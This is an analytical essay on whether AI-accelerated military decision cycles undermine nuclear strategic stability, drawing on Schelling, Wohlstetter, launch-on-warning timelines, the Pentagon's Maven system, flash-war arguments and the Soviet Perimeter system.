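# Does faster automated decision-making undermine strategic stability? The argument from Cold War crises

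## Strategic stability and the steps of a military decision

Strategic stability is a situation in which no nuclear-armed rival sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Strategists developed the idea during the Cold War and argued mostly about how many weapons each side had and how many would survive an attack. Time has become central to the debate because armed forces now use artificial intelligence to act sooner after detecting something. People who study nuclear weapons disagree about how this affects the risk of nuclear war. Some cite Cold War crises, especially the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, to argue that leaders kept the peace because they had time to check and reconsider. Others reply that a quick and certain response deters attack. Still others think the effect depends on which step of the response gets faster and how well each side's weapons could survive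 a first strike.

### The vocabulary of stability

By the 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union had reached something like strategic stability. Each had far more warheads than the other could destroy in a single strike, so an attacker could expect devastating retaliation. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, the only war still possible in a stable balance is a deliberate one, which a government starts because it sees no other way to protect its core interests, not because waiting looks more dangerous than attacking. Some writers use the term more broadly, and American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* also includes the absence of a runaway arms race, but the speed of decisions matters mainly for the narrower meaning.

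Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability concerned with the pressure to strike first during a crisis. If a country parks all its nuclear bombers on two airfields, for example, its leaders will want to use them at the first sign of trouble, and a rival that knows this will want to hit the airfields first. The usual remedy is a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. A missile submarine on patrol provides one because it can still fire if its home port is destroyed.

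Deterrence means using threats to stop an opponent from acting, as when NATO warned Moscow that an invasion of Western Europe could bring nuclear retaliation. Compellence means using threats to make an opponent act or back down, as when President Kennedy demanded in 1962 that the Soviet Union take its missiles out of Cuba. A deterrent threat can stand for decades with nothing happening, but a compellent threat needs some kind of deadline because otherwise the opponent can wait.

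### Four steps, and who gets the time saved

A decision cycle consists of detecting an event, assessing it, deciding how to respond, and acting. For example, when an air-defence radar detects an unknown aircraft, operators assess whether it is an airliner or a bomber. A commander then decides whether to send up fighters, and if they are sent, the interception is the action.

Automation can shorten any one of these steps without shortening the others. In detection, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told a conference that commanders who once waited hours for new satellite images now get them in minutes, with possible targets already marked (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026). Faster images don't change how long a commander takes to choose or how long a missile takes to fly. For assessment, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes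 software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024, which uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. A program that ranks the available weapons against a target speeds up the decision. Automated action is much older than modern AI. The Texas National Security Review essay notes that once a human activates the American system for sending nuclear launch orders, it delivers the order to commanders in the field automatically.

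Whether any of this adds to a leader's time to think is a matter of subtraction. Suppose a government must respond to something before a deadline that it does not control:

*time to decide = time until the deadline − detection − assessment − action*

If automation cuts three minutes from detection or assessment, the leader can have three more minutes to decide, or the headquarters can act three minutes sooner. Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, described the second use in March 2026 when he said AI tools let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react" (quoted in Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

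The other side's action step often sets the deadline for a decision. If a state replaces a missile that takes 30 minutes to arrive with one that takes 15, its rival's leader loses 15 minutes, however good the rival's sensors are. So when armed forces announce "faster decision-making", they may mean a change that gives their own leaders more time or one that leaves their opponent's leaders less. Shortening the launch procedure, from the order to lift-off, gives the leader who orders the launch more time to decide. It takes little warning time from the rival, whose satellites detect a missile only after lift-off, though the rival may lose the warning it used to get from visible preparations.

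### The minutes in a missile warning

In nuclear early warning, the option that leaves the least time for a decision is launch on warning, which means launching when sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has landed. Some strategists value this option as a deterrent. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a disarmament researcher at Princeton, dated the American procedure to the early 1960s in Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*. Ballistic missiles had just shortened the time for a response, and officials wanted to be able to answer an attack before it destroyed their command posts.

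A missile from the opposite side of the planet reaches US territory in about 30 minutes and one from a forward-deployed submarine in about 15, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority*. In a timeline by the disarmament group Global Zero (2020), infrared satellites detect the hot plume of a Russian missile one minute after launch. The first ballistic missile warning radars gave commanders only about 15 minutes' notice, according to a declassified history at the National Security Archive. By detecting launches earlier, satellites therefore nearly doubled the warning time for a land-based attack, and all the time gained was available for assessment and decision.

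Warning crews then have to establish that the attack is real, which takes a good part of the half hour on a timeline from NTI, a Washington non-profit that works on nuclear security. In an emergency conference, the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and other military advisers then give the president their assessment of the possible attack. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, explains the options for retaliation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024). Blair said in BloombergQuint's *Trump and the Nuclear Football* (2017) that this briefing might last no more than half a minute if the country is under attack.

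The order also takes time to carry out. According to an analysis of presidential decision time on NTI's site, the launch process takes two minutes for land-based missiles and twelve for submarine-launched ones. According to The Strategist, an Australian policy site, missiles leave their silos four minutes after the president's command. The two figures for silos probably count from different starting points. A 1975 report by the RAND research institute, published by the National Security Archive (2019), estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president's decision. This figure is more useful because a missile just above its silo is still close to the warheads falling on the silo.

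Put together, in minutes:

| | Land-based missile | Missile from a forward submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time to US territory | 30 | 15 |
| Satellite detection | 1 | 1 |
| From the president's decision to US missiles at high altitude | 7 | 7 |
| Left for assessment, conference, briefing and decision | 22 | 7 |

In 2017, Blair gave two estimates of how much of the 22 minutes the president gets. He told BloombergQuint it was no more than six minutes, and wrote in The Japan Times that it was at most ten. The published estimates are less independent than they look, because both come from Blair, who co-founded Global Zero and spent decades warning about mistaken launches. Still, both fit within the limits set by the RAND and NTI figures.

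If the six-minute figure is right, the other sixteen minutes go to verification, getting people to the phone, the briefing, and any margin the planners keep. Software that shortened verification by five minutes could nearly double the president's time to decide. In the submarine case, seven minutes have to cover everything, and a president who used six of them would leave one for finding out whether the attack was real.

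The pressure to launch quickly applies only to weapons that the attack would destroy. The Council on Foreign Relations points out that the president is not obliged to launch on warning, and defenders of the current posture add that the United States has nuclear forces that would survive an attack. The twelve minutes that a submarine needs to launch hardly matter, because a submarine at sea can still fire the next day.

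### Where armed forces use AI now

The best-documented military AI system is the US Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with software for sifting drone video. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, the system draws on many sources of data (179 at US Central Command in 2024) and uses image-recognition models to put yellow boxes around possible targets in live satellite or drone video. One user can select a target, compare the weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result on a single screen. Staff used to do this across eight or nine separate systems.

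All four steps pass through the same program, but the savings probably come mostly in the first two. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who was Project Maven's founding director, told an interviewer that people once spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. CSIS reports that in exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the US cell in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. This comparison measures the labour saved at equal output and gives no figure for the time saved on any single decision.

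The air war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026, tested Maven on a large scale. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and Stanley gave the total as "13,000 targets in 38 days" in Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, an average of about 340 a day. Classified use of the system rose 89 percent from one month to the next. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, say the pace was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. None of these figures separates the effect of the software from the effect of the number of aircraft, bases and munitions available. They show that planning kept up with a very fast campaign, but not that AI made the campaign ten times faster.

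The war's best-known error also came on the first day, when a US cruise missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps did not yet show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school, and that the site had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and blamed human error. The two accounts are compatible, since the outdated data was a human failure that a later check might have caught.

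Adoption has spread well beyond that war. Defense One reported in September 2026 that all US combatant commands use Maven. A Pentagon strategy from January 2026 requires the department to adopt frontier models, the most capable AI systems on the market, within 30 days of their release. However, Kane and Chaudhry note that the department then missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. Ordinary use is also less widespread than the headline figures suggest. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI at all in June.

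NATO's operational headquarters committed to Maven in April 2025, as Breaking Defense reported in *NATO picks Palantir’s Maven AI for military planning, amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025). The NATO version reached what the alliance calls full technical operational capability on June 22, 2026, and is cleared to run on NATO's classified network. NATO (2026) expects to extend it to all the subordinate headquarters of its operational command. Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026) reports that about 550 people at the alliance's Joint Warfare Centre used it in exercises, partly to improve the decision cycle.

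Nuclear command and control has moved far more slowly. It consists of the people, sensors, procedures and communications through which leaders order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Agahi wrote in November 2026 that American early-warning systems are semi-automated and that human operators still interpret the sensor data. Two months earlier, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had announced plans for software that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to identify threats. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and operations, although they mention some work on the cybersecurity of nuclear communications. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, found no evidence that any nuclear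 state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command and control. Several governments have pledged to keep humans in control of nuclear use.

That finding is slightly at odds with a statement Shanahan also quotes. Gen. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told a Senate subcommittee in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. How far the two conflict depends largely on what counts as part of the nuclear system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate systems for nuclear command, control and communications, and far more ordinary sensors and networks feed into them or could. Shanahan considers AI in those sensors and networks "all but certain", and includes Project Maven's image-recognition models among the tools that could shape a nuclear decision. A president might therefore weigh an assessment without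 knowing that AI had helped produce it.

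## The case that faster decisions make crises more dangerous

The worry about speed is much older than AI. Two governments that both prefer peace can still go to war if each thinks the other may be about to attack and that whoever strikes first will have the advantage. The less time they have, the harder it is to find out whether the fear is justified.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave this idea its best-known form in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960). In his example, an armed householder goes downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave. But the householder may think the burglar is going to shoot, the burglar may think the householder thinks so, and either may fire in self-defence.

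Schelling then asked whether fear feeds on itself like this when both sides think clearly, and concluded that it mostly doesn't. He gave each side a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, whether through irrationality, a mistake or a hidden preference for war, and worked out how a calculating opponent would respond. With the payoffs in his example, both sides would choose to hold back if each had a 20 percent chance of attacking irrationally. Each could see that the other would make the same choice, so fear of the other's fear added nothing. At 80 percent, both would attack. Suspicion never built up gradually between these outcomes. An attack depended on whether the basic danger was enough to make one side shoot, so it matters a great deal where that threshold lies.

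### How speed lowers the threshold

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose a government counts peace as costing 0 and suffering a first strike as costing 100. Striking first costs it 70, because the rival can still retaliate with whatever survives. If the government waits, and thinks the rival will attack with probability *p*, its expected cost is 100*p*. If it strikes, it pays 70 for certain. Striking first looks better only when

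*100p > 70, or p > 0.70*

Suppose faster targeting destroys more of the rival's missiles before they can move, reducing the loss from striking first to 40 and the threshold to 40 percent. A leader who sees a 50 percent chance of attack would have waited before but would now strike, even though the rival is no more hostile.

Schelling's general formula explains the drop. It compares the loss from attacking unnecessarily with the extra loss from waiting when an attack is coming. With the slower forces, these losses are 70 and 30. With the faster forces, they are 40 and 60, so waiting by mistake has become worse than attacking by mistake.

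The rival can make the same calculation. If it has the same technology, its own threshold for attacking has also fallen to 40 percent. And because it knows that the first government now needs less provocation, it has more reason to expect an attack.

This example depends on two assumptions. The first is that leaders would attack whenever the formula favored it. Real leaders presumably have a horror of starting a nuclear war, and few would attack at 41 percent on the basis of a formula. The second is that speed makes a first strike more effective. If the rival keeps submarines at sea that no targeting software can find, striking first might lead to a loss of 95, and the threshold would then be 95 percent.

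### The premium on haste

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling argued that the greatest danger of peace collapsing into all-out war came from the advantage of striking first or retaliating quickly. He wrote that weapons that reward haste in a crisis put "a premium on war itself".

Schelling's historical example was 1914. The European armies relied on railway timetables that nobody could suspend halfway without stranding men, horses and ammunition. Russia had one plan for mobilising against Austria alone and another for mobilising against Germany too, and its railways could not switch from the smaller plan to the larger. The tsar had to choose between leaving Russia open to a German attack and appearing to prepare an attack on Germany. Schelling thought that if the continental powers had been islands, a few days' delay would have done them little harm and they could have waited until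 the situation became clearer.

*Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) argues that the danger of accidents lies in the decisions that follow them. A radar operator who mistakes a seagull for a bomber does no harm if there is time to look again. Critics said that keeping some nuclear bombers in the air at all times would cause more accidents. Schelling replied that even if it did, those bombers would survive a surprise attack, so the government would feel less need to react to an unclear warning. By the same reasoning, an AI warning system's error rate matters less than what people have to do in response to its warnings, and how soon.

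Schelling thought instability could have some benefits. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation* (2026), a blog post of long extracts from the book, includes his remark that a canoe can be safer than a rowboat if it makes the passengers more careful. Similarly, fear of an accidental war might discourage governments from reckless adventures, but only if they notice the danger in time to pull back.

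### Less time to find an error

Schelling could not get a spiral of fear from two clear-headed players alone, but one appeared when he gave them an imperfect warning system. Such a system can miss a real attack or report one that isn't happening, and with the same quality of equipment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. As a government grows more worried, it demands less evidence before it responds. This raises the chance that it attacks on a false alarm, which gives its rival good reason to demand less evidence too.

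In this model, both sides would be better off if both became harder to alarm. Schelling saw that they would struggle to agree on this, because neither can observe how much evidence the other requires. AI doesn't fix this problem, because a satellite that can photograph a radar dish still can't show the settings of the software that interprets the radar's signals.

Time is one of the few things that ease the trade-off, because it allows a second look or a check against a second sensor, which can reduce both kinds of error at once. Without that time, a government has to choose which error it would rather make.

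A second look is especially valuable because real attacks are rare. Suppose, again for illustration, that a system never misses an attack and gives one false alarm every ten years. If real attacks come once in a thousand years, about 100 of every 101 alarms are false. Yet operators who have watched the same system correctly label thousands of aircraft and satellites will be inclined to believe its alarms.

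Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Contrary evidence takes time to collect, because an operator has to call another radar station, look at the raw data, or ask whether an attack makes political sense, as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983. An operator with ten minutes may do all of this and still defer to the machine out of habit, but with only one minute, the machine's output may be the only evidence available. Routine strengthens the bias, because an operator who has checked a thousand outputs and found nothing wrong learns to see checking as a waste of time.

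A system's good record in peacetime may also be a poor guide to its performance in a crisis. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as one of the main obstacles to using AI safely in nuclear decisions. When tension rises, bombers disperse, submarines leave port and radars switch on in combinations that may be very rare in the system's training data.

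A similar error has already reached military planners. During the war with Iran in spring 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. According to Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, the military began planning a response. The report was false, and AI had helped produce it. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, judged the danger greater, a strong conclusion to draw from an episode that ended without an attack. But the error did reach operational planning in a matter involving two nuclear powers, and a faster planning process would have left less time to catch it. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics raised the same concern about targeting, warning that it may move faster than people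 can authenticate the software's output, as Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*.

### Less time to send and read signals

When something goes wrong in a crisis, telling the other side may be the most useful thing a government can do. In his 1960 article, Schelling proposed that after an accident each government should tell its rival what had happened and ask it to hold off, so that the rival would not have to guess. He also considered how the two sides would stand down. If both have gone on high alert, whichever relaxes first is exposed, so they need to negotiate a schedule while both forces are ready to fire.

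All this is slow because somebody has to establish what happened, convince superiors and get a message approved. The recipients then have to decide whether it is a trick, and get new orders to their own forces before those forces act on the old ones. Software can speed up the drafting and translation, but it probably helps much less with judging whether the other side is lying.

Military movements also act as signals, and they are easy to misread. During the Cuban crisis, the United States dispersed bombers to civilian airfields. *Arms and Influence* treats this as mainly defensive, since scattered bombers are harder to destroy and may even be less ready for a coordinated attack. An observer in Moscow could easily have seen it as preparation for a strike. The best evidence against that reading was that no attack came as time passed, and in October 1962 both governments had days to notice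 this.

Restraint takes time to recognise. If a ship's captain holds fire for five minutes after a near miss, an opposing captain who also takes minutes to decide can recognise the gesture. An automated system that responds in two seconds will have fired before the restraint is apparent.

### When automated systems react to each other

A flash war is rapid escalation caused by automated systems that react to one another before people can intervene. For example, two rival navies might have drones on patrol. One navy programs its drones to lock their radar onto anything that comes within five kilometres. The other programs its drones to jam any radar that locks onto them. The first navy's rules treat jamming as the start of an attack and allow its drones to shoot. Each rule looks reasonable by itself, but together they can turn a routine encounter into an exchange of fire within seconds. Neither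 navy could discover this by testing only its own drones.

No flash war has happened, so the argument relies on an analogy with the US stock market crash of May 6, 2010. The market regulators explained the crash in a joint report that September, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. A fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a rate of 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency trading programs bought some of the contracts and then began passing them back and forth. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts among themselves and others but increased their net holdings by only about 200. This trading raised the volume, which made the fund company's program sell faster.

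The Dow Jones index fell almost 1,000 points that afternoon, much of it within minutes. Then an automatic safeguard halted futures trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. By then some shares had sold for a penny, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades. As far as regulators could tell, the programs had mostly worked as designed.

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the drafting of the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomous weapons, made the comparison well known in *Army of None* (2018). He considers how the crash ended as important as how it began. An exchange can halt all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards, but no authority can order rival armed forces to stop, and nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship. Armed forces also put much of their effort into deceiving each other. Deception was alleged even in the market, where prosecutors later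 charged a London trader with contributing to the crash by placing fake orders to mislead other traders' programs.

The main objection to the flash war argument is that missiles and armies move far more slowly than trades. An intercontinental missile takes half an hour to arrive, a bomber takes hours, and an army may need weeks to get into position. After a clash of drones, many people would have to make decisions before a nuclear launch. This rules out the crudest version of the argument, in which software escalates a border incident into a nuclear exchange in the time it took the market to fall.

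The argument that travel time slows a crisis has less force in cyber operations, where almost nothing has to move physically. Moore and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that the Slammer worm of 2003 infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable computers on the internet within ten minutes. Slammer spread blindly and no automated opponent struck back, so it shows how fast an attack can spread but not how a conflict would escalate. Still, an attack that spread this fast through a warning or communications network could leave leaders unable to tell whether somebody was trying to blind them before a strike.

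Forces at close range have the same problem. A subsonic anti-ship missile flying just above the waves crosses a ship's radar horizon at roughly 30 kilometres, which gives the crew about 100 seconds to respond. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), by the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer, considers even shorter distances. It describes swarms of armed drones from two rivals operating close together in a crisis, each under pressure to shoot before it loses the chance. A glint of sunlight that looked like a rocket flame could be enough to make them fire. Small drones may also run low on power, which would give their owners a problem that *Arms and Influence* describes with bombers. Once bombers are in the air they can't wait for long, and after a recall they are less ready than before they took off.

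The flash war scenario is therefore more convincing as an explanation of how a crisis might start or suddenly get worse than of how it would escalate to nuclear use. After the shooting stops, leaders may have hours to think, but they will have casualties to explain and no quick way to learn whether the other side acted deliberately.

### The fear of losing quickly

Whether leaders do have those hours depends partly on how secure they feel. If country A gets much better at finding and hitting mobile missile launchers, country B can no longer count on its launchers surviving a first strike. A World Economic Forum (2018) article that quotes RAND researcher Edward Geist described a surveillance system that combined drone feeds, satellite data and social media posts so well that a rival feared it could no longer hit back. It would be enough for the rival to believe that the system might work.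 Lin (2025), in *Nuclear Weapons in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, also lists an adversary's use of AI to compromise the survival of nuclear forces, and treats it separately from the mistakes a country might make with its own AI.

B's best remedy is to build forces that are harder to find or destroy, but that takes years and a lot of money. Changing its procedures to launch on warning is much quicker. Schelling thought a force that could respond within fifteen minutes might deter very well, but that it left its owner with an awful choice whenever a warning was unclear. The owner could launch and perhaps start a war by mistake, or wait and perhaps lose the force. With a secure second-strike capability, a government could wait for better evidence, and its rival, knowing this, could be calmer too.

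Another option is predelegation, or giving subordinates advance authority to use weapons under set conditions. President Eisenhower gave some US commanders such authority in the late 1950s, for cases in which an attack left no time to consult him or made consulting him impossible. With predelegation, killing the leader is less likely to prevent retaliation. But it also lets more people make the decision, and they may know little about what is happening elsewhere or what the two governments are saying to each other.

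Country A then faces a rival that is more likely to launch by mistake. In the worked example, A's new technology lowered the threshold for striking first, and B's reaction to it has now raised A's estimate of *p*, although neither government has become more willing to start a war for its own sake.

### Weapons, advice and judgement

People who hold this view disagree about the main cause of the danger. Altmann and Sauer worry about weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, and want international limits on them. Scharre is also concerned about such weapons interacting, but he has been more doubtful that a broad ban would hold and puts more emphasis on keeping people able to stop an operation that is going wrong.

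James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, focuses more on software that advises people. His *AI and the Bomb* (2023) opens with a fictional war over Taiwan that turns nuclear within hours. He is largely concerned with false or manipulated information and with leaders who trust a machine's recommendation too readily, and who can therefore be formally in charge but have little real control. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a conference paper on nuclear decision-making, goes further and argues that such software may systematically push leaders towards aggression, partly by speeding up their decisions to use force.

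Slovic and Lin (2026) focus on human psychology in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. They argue that warnings, images and reports now arrive faster than people can digest them, and that even accurate information can be dangerous. In one of their examples, AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official interprets the movement as hostile preparation.

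Slovic and Lin's evidence is a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults considered a winnable ground war with Iran. Some could choose a nuclear strike that would end the war sooner but kill 100,000 civilians, and 31.6 percent preferred this to fighting on. Among those offered a strike that would kill 2 million, 27.6 percent preferred it. Slovic and Lin attribute this small difference to psychic numbing, the failure of people's feelings to keep pace with the number of victims. When the participants later saw both strikes side by side, support for the larger one fell to 5.1 percent.

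This seems to favour slower decisions, since comparing options takes time, but the same comparison raised support for using either nuclear option to 40 percent because the smaller strike now looked moderate. The experiment didn't vary how long people had to decide, so it provides little evidence about the effect of speed. If anything, it suggests that extra time helps only if leaders use it well, so Slovic and Lin ask for institutional safeguards against leaders' worst impulses as well as better information.

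These disagreements affect what would count as a solution. According to Chatham House, Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and other nuclear-armed states could join them. Such an agreement would guard against a machine launching nuclear weapons by itself. It would not have helped with the false report on the Chinese ship, and it would not help an official who sees an accurate picture of missile launchers and has three minutes to decide what it means.

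## The case that a faster response deters

A slow response can also lead to war. If a government expects to destroy its rival's missiles before they leave the ground, or to seize a province before help arrives, it may attack when it would otherwise have held back. People who want faster responses mostly accept that haste causes mistakes, but they worry more that a rival will attack because it expects no effective response.

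### Surviving an attack by leaving before it lands

The argument owes a great deal to Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at RAND. In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter (1958) argued that owning nuclear weapons was not enough, because "to deter an attack means being able to strike back in spite of it." He was replying to the many Western politicians and commentators of the late 1950s who believed that nuclear weapons had made a major war almost impossible.

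One journalist suggested that ten obsolete bombers armed with hydrogen bombs would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter estimated that even if the bombers were kept in extremely strong shelters at ten separate sites, each would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. A Soviet planner who made the same estimate would have little reason to fear them.

Wohlstetter listed six hurdles for a force meant to retaliate. It has to operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order, reach enemy territory, get past the defences, and destroy targets that may be sheltered. The attacker can concentrate on whichever hurdle the force looks least able to clear. Speed helps mainly with surviving the attack and receiving the order, because a missile that has already left its silo can't be destroyed there, and an attacker has less chance to interrupt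 an order that takes seconds to send.

Launch on warning depends on speed. Gen. Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the control systems of the Soviet land-based missile force, described the timing in a 1992 interview published by the National Security Archive. Soviet satellites could detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, but commanders didn't consider an attack confirmed until radar had traced the missiles' path, about 14 minutes before impact. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites, and the missiles needed 60 seconds to get ready. If leaders took ten minutes to decide after radar confirmation, the missiles would leave a little under three minutes before the first warhead landed. An earlier Soviet missile needed 20 minutes to get ready, so it could not have launched in time.

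An attacker who expects to hit empty silos gains much less by striking first. The threat of launching on warning may work even if the defender would rather wait. Russia's nuclear doctrine has mentioned this option since 2020, but Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, suggests that the government may have included it partly to make an attacker less certain, without making it the preferred option.

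Wohlstetter doubted that greater alertness alone would protect American bombers. He expected the Soviet Union to become able to attack with almost no warning, and a force that depends on warning fails if none comes. He also counted false alarms among the peacetime problems a retaliatory force must overcome. Launch on warning is one answer to the vulnerability he described, but it copes badly with false alarms.

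### Stopping an attack or punishing it

A fast response can deter by denial or by punishment. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes denial as a threat to make the attack fail and punishment as a threat to hurt the attacker in return.

Suppose a country needs four days to occupy a neighbour's border province. If the neighbour's allies need seven days to send troops, the attacker will be dug in when they arrive. The allies then have to drive it out or persuade it to leave, which is compellence rather than deterrence. Compellence is generally harder, partly because the attacker has to back down publicly. If the allies can arrive in two days, the attacker has to expect a battle before it has occupied the province, and may decide not to attack.

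Governments have often tried to deter attacks by moving troops quickly, with mixed results. In such cases, each day saved has a direct effect. Moving troops can alarm a rival, but a government that has misread the situation can at least order them home, which it can't do with a launched ballistic missile.

Punishment works differently. Suppose an attacker values a conquest at 10 and would lose 1,000 if the victim retaliated with nuclear weapons. If *q* is the chance of retaliation, attacking pays only when

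*10 > 1,000q, or q < 1 percent*

These numbers are invented, but they show why nuclear threats can deter even an attacker who thinks retaliation is unlikely, and why a disarming first strike is so tempting. The conquest looks worthwhile if the attacker can cut the chance of retaliation to half a percent, but not if a faster response keeps it at 2 percent. Retaliation a day later would hurt just as much, so speed adds to this kind of deterrence only when the weapons, or the people who can order their use, might not survive that long.

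### Making a threat believable by giving up control

Even if the weapons survive a nuclear attack, the attacker may doubt that anyone will use them. Retaliation can't bring back the dead, and it may provoke a second attack on whatever is left, so a sensible leader might hold back.

Schelling's solution was commitment, which means giving up the freedom to back down. The usual illustration is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. Schwartz and Horowitz apply this to machines. A computer doesn't check whether retaliation has become pointless unless somebody programs it to, so a threat that a computer will carry out may be more believable. They count launch-on-warning policies among the other ways leaders can commit themselves.

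Schelling also saw that a government can make a threat without promising to carry it out. If two mountain climbers are roped together, neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. Schelling called this a "threat that leaves something to chance." Each side raises the risk of a disaster that neither wants, and the one that can bear less risk gives way.

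In another of Schelling's examples, a little black box has a fixed chance each day of starting a war, and its owner can't stop it until the opponent complies with a demand. If the daily chance is 1 percent, the chance of war is about 10 percent within ten days and about 26 percent within thirty, so the opponent has good reason to comply early. Schelling thought that the more automatic the device, "the less incentive the enemy has to test my intentions" (quoted in Johnson 2023, *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*).

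Throwing away the steering wheel and switching on the black box create different risks. The first is like building a perfectly reliable system that retaliates only after an attack, which would be harmless as long as nobody attacked, whereas the black box endangers both sides every day that it is on. People who propose automated retaliation have a reliable system of this kind in mind, but any real system has some chance of a false trigger, so it is also to some extent a black box.

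Aggressors can also use commitment to make their threats more believable. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) imagine Russia invading Estonia and threatening automated nuclear strikes if NATO intervenes. Their survey of British legislators and the public gives some evidence that automation would make this threat more believable. If both sides committed themselves to incompatible demands, neither could back down to avoid a conflict.

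### How Perimeter worked

The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine. David Hoffman, a journalist who wrote a history of the late Cold War arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear "decapitation" in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to station Pershing II missiles in Europe. Such an attack would kill them before they could respond. The United States had dealt with a similar fear partly by predelegation, which gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons. According to Blair (2014), the Soviet leadership found this unacceptable in a highly centralised political system, so it dug deep command bunkers and turned to automation.

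The result was Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand. Most accounts agree on the general sequence:

1. Soviet leaders receive a warning and confer over a secure network. If they take it seriously, they send what Podvig calls a preliminary command. In peacetime, the launch systems physically cannot carry out a launch order, and this command makes them able to. Because it doesn't launch anything, leaders can send it on weaker evidence than they would want before starting a nuclear war.
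2. The preliminary command also gives a reserve command post authority to order a launch if certain conditions are met.
3. The post checks whether nuclear weapons have exploded on Soviet territory and whether it has lost contact with the leadership and the General Staff. If the General Staff still answers, the system stays dormant, according to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, an extract from a book on AI.
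4. If the conditions are met, the post orders the launch of special command rockets. In the account that Blair (1993), in *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons*, gave to the public, these stood in silos or on mobile launchers as far as 600 miles away.
5. The rockets fly for about half an hour and transmit launch codes directly to the nuclear missiles below, which then fire without any action by their crews.

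On November 13, 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet missiles fired 40 minutes apart but saw little significance in them. Blair later learned that the first was a command rocket, which had relayed a launch order to the second, an intercontinental missile in Kazakhstan. The launches were a rehearsal of Perimeter. The system went on combat duty in 1985, according to an article in West Hawaii Today (2012) about Col. Valery Yarynich, who had helped perfect it.

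The United States had a very similar set of rockets, as The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn’t Have An Automatic “Dead Hand” Trigger* points out. The dispute is about what happens between the third and fourth steps, and whether a person has to decide.

Blair described a small team that carried out mechanical procedures while machines did the rest. Korobushin went further, saying that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the launch, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When his interviewer asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, he replied that it was off and would be activated only in a crisis.

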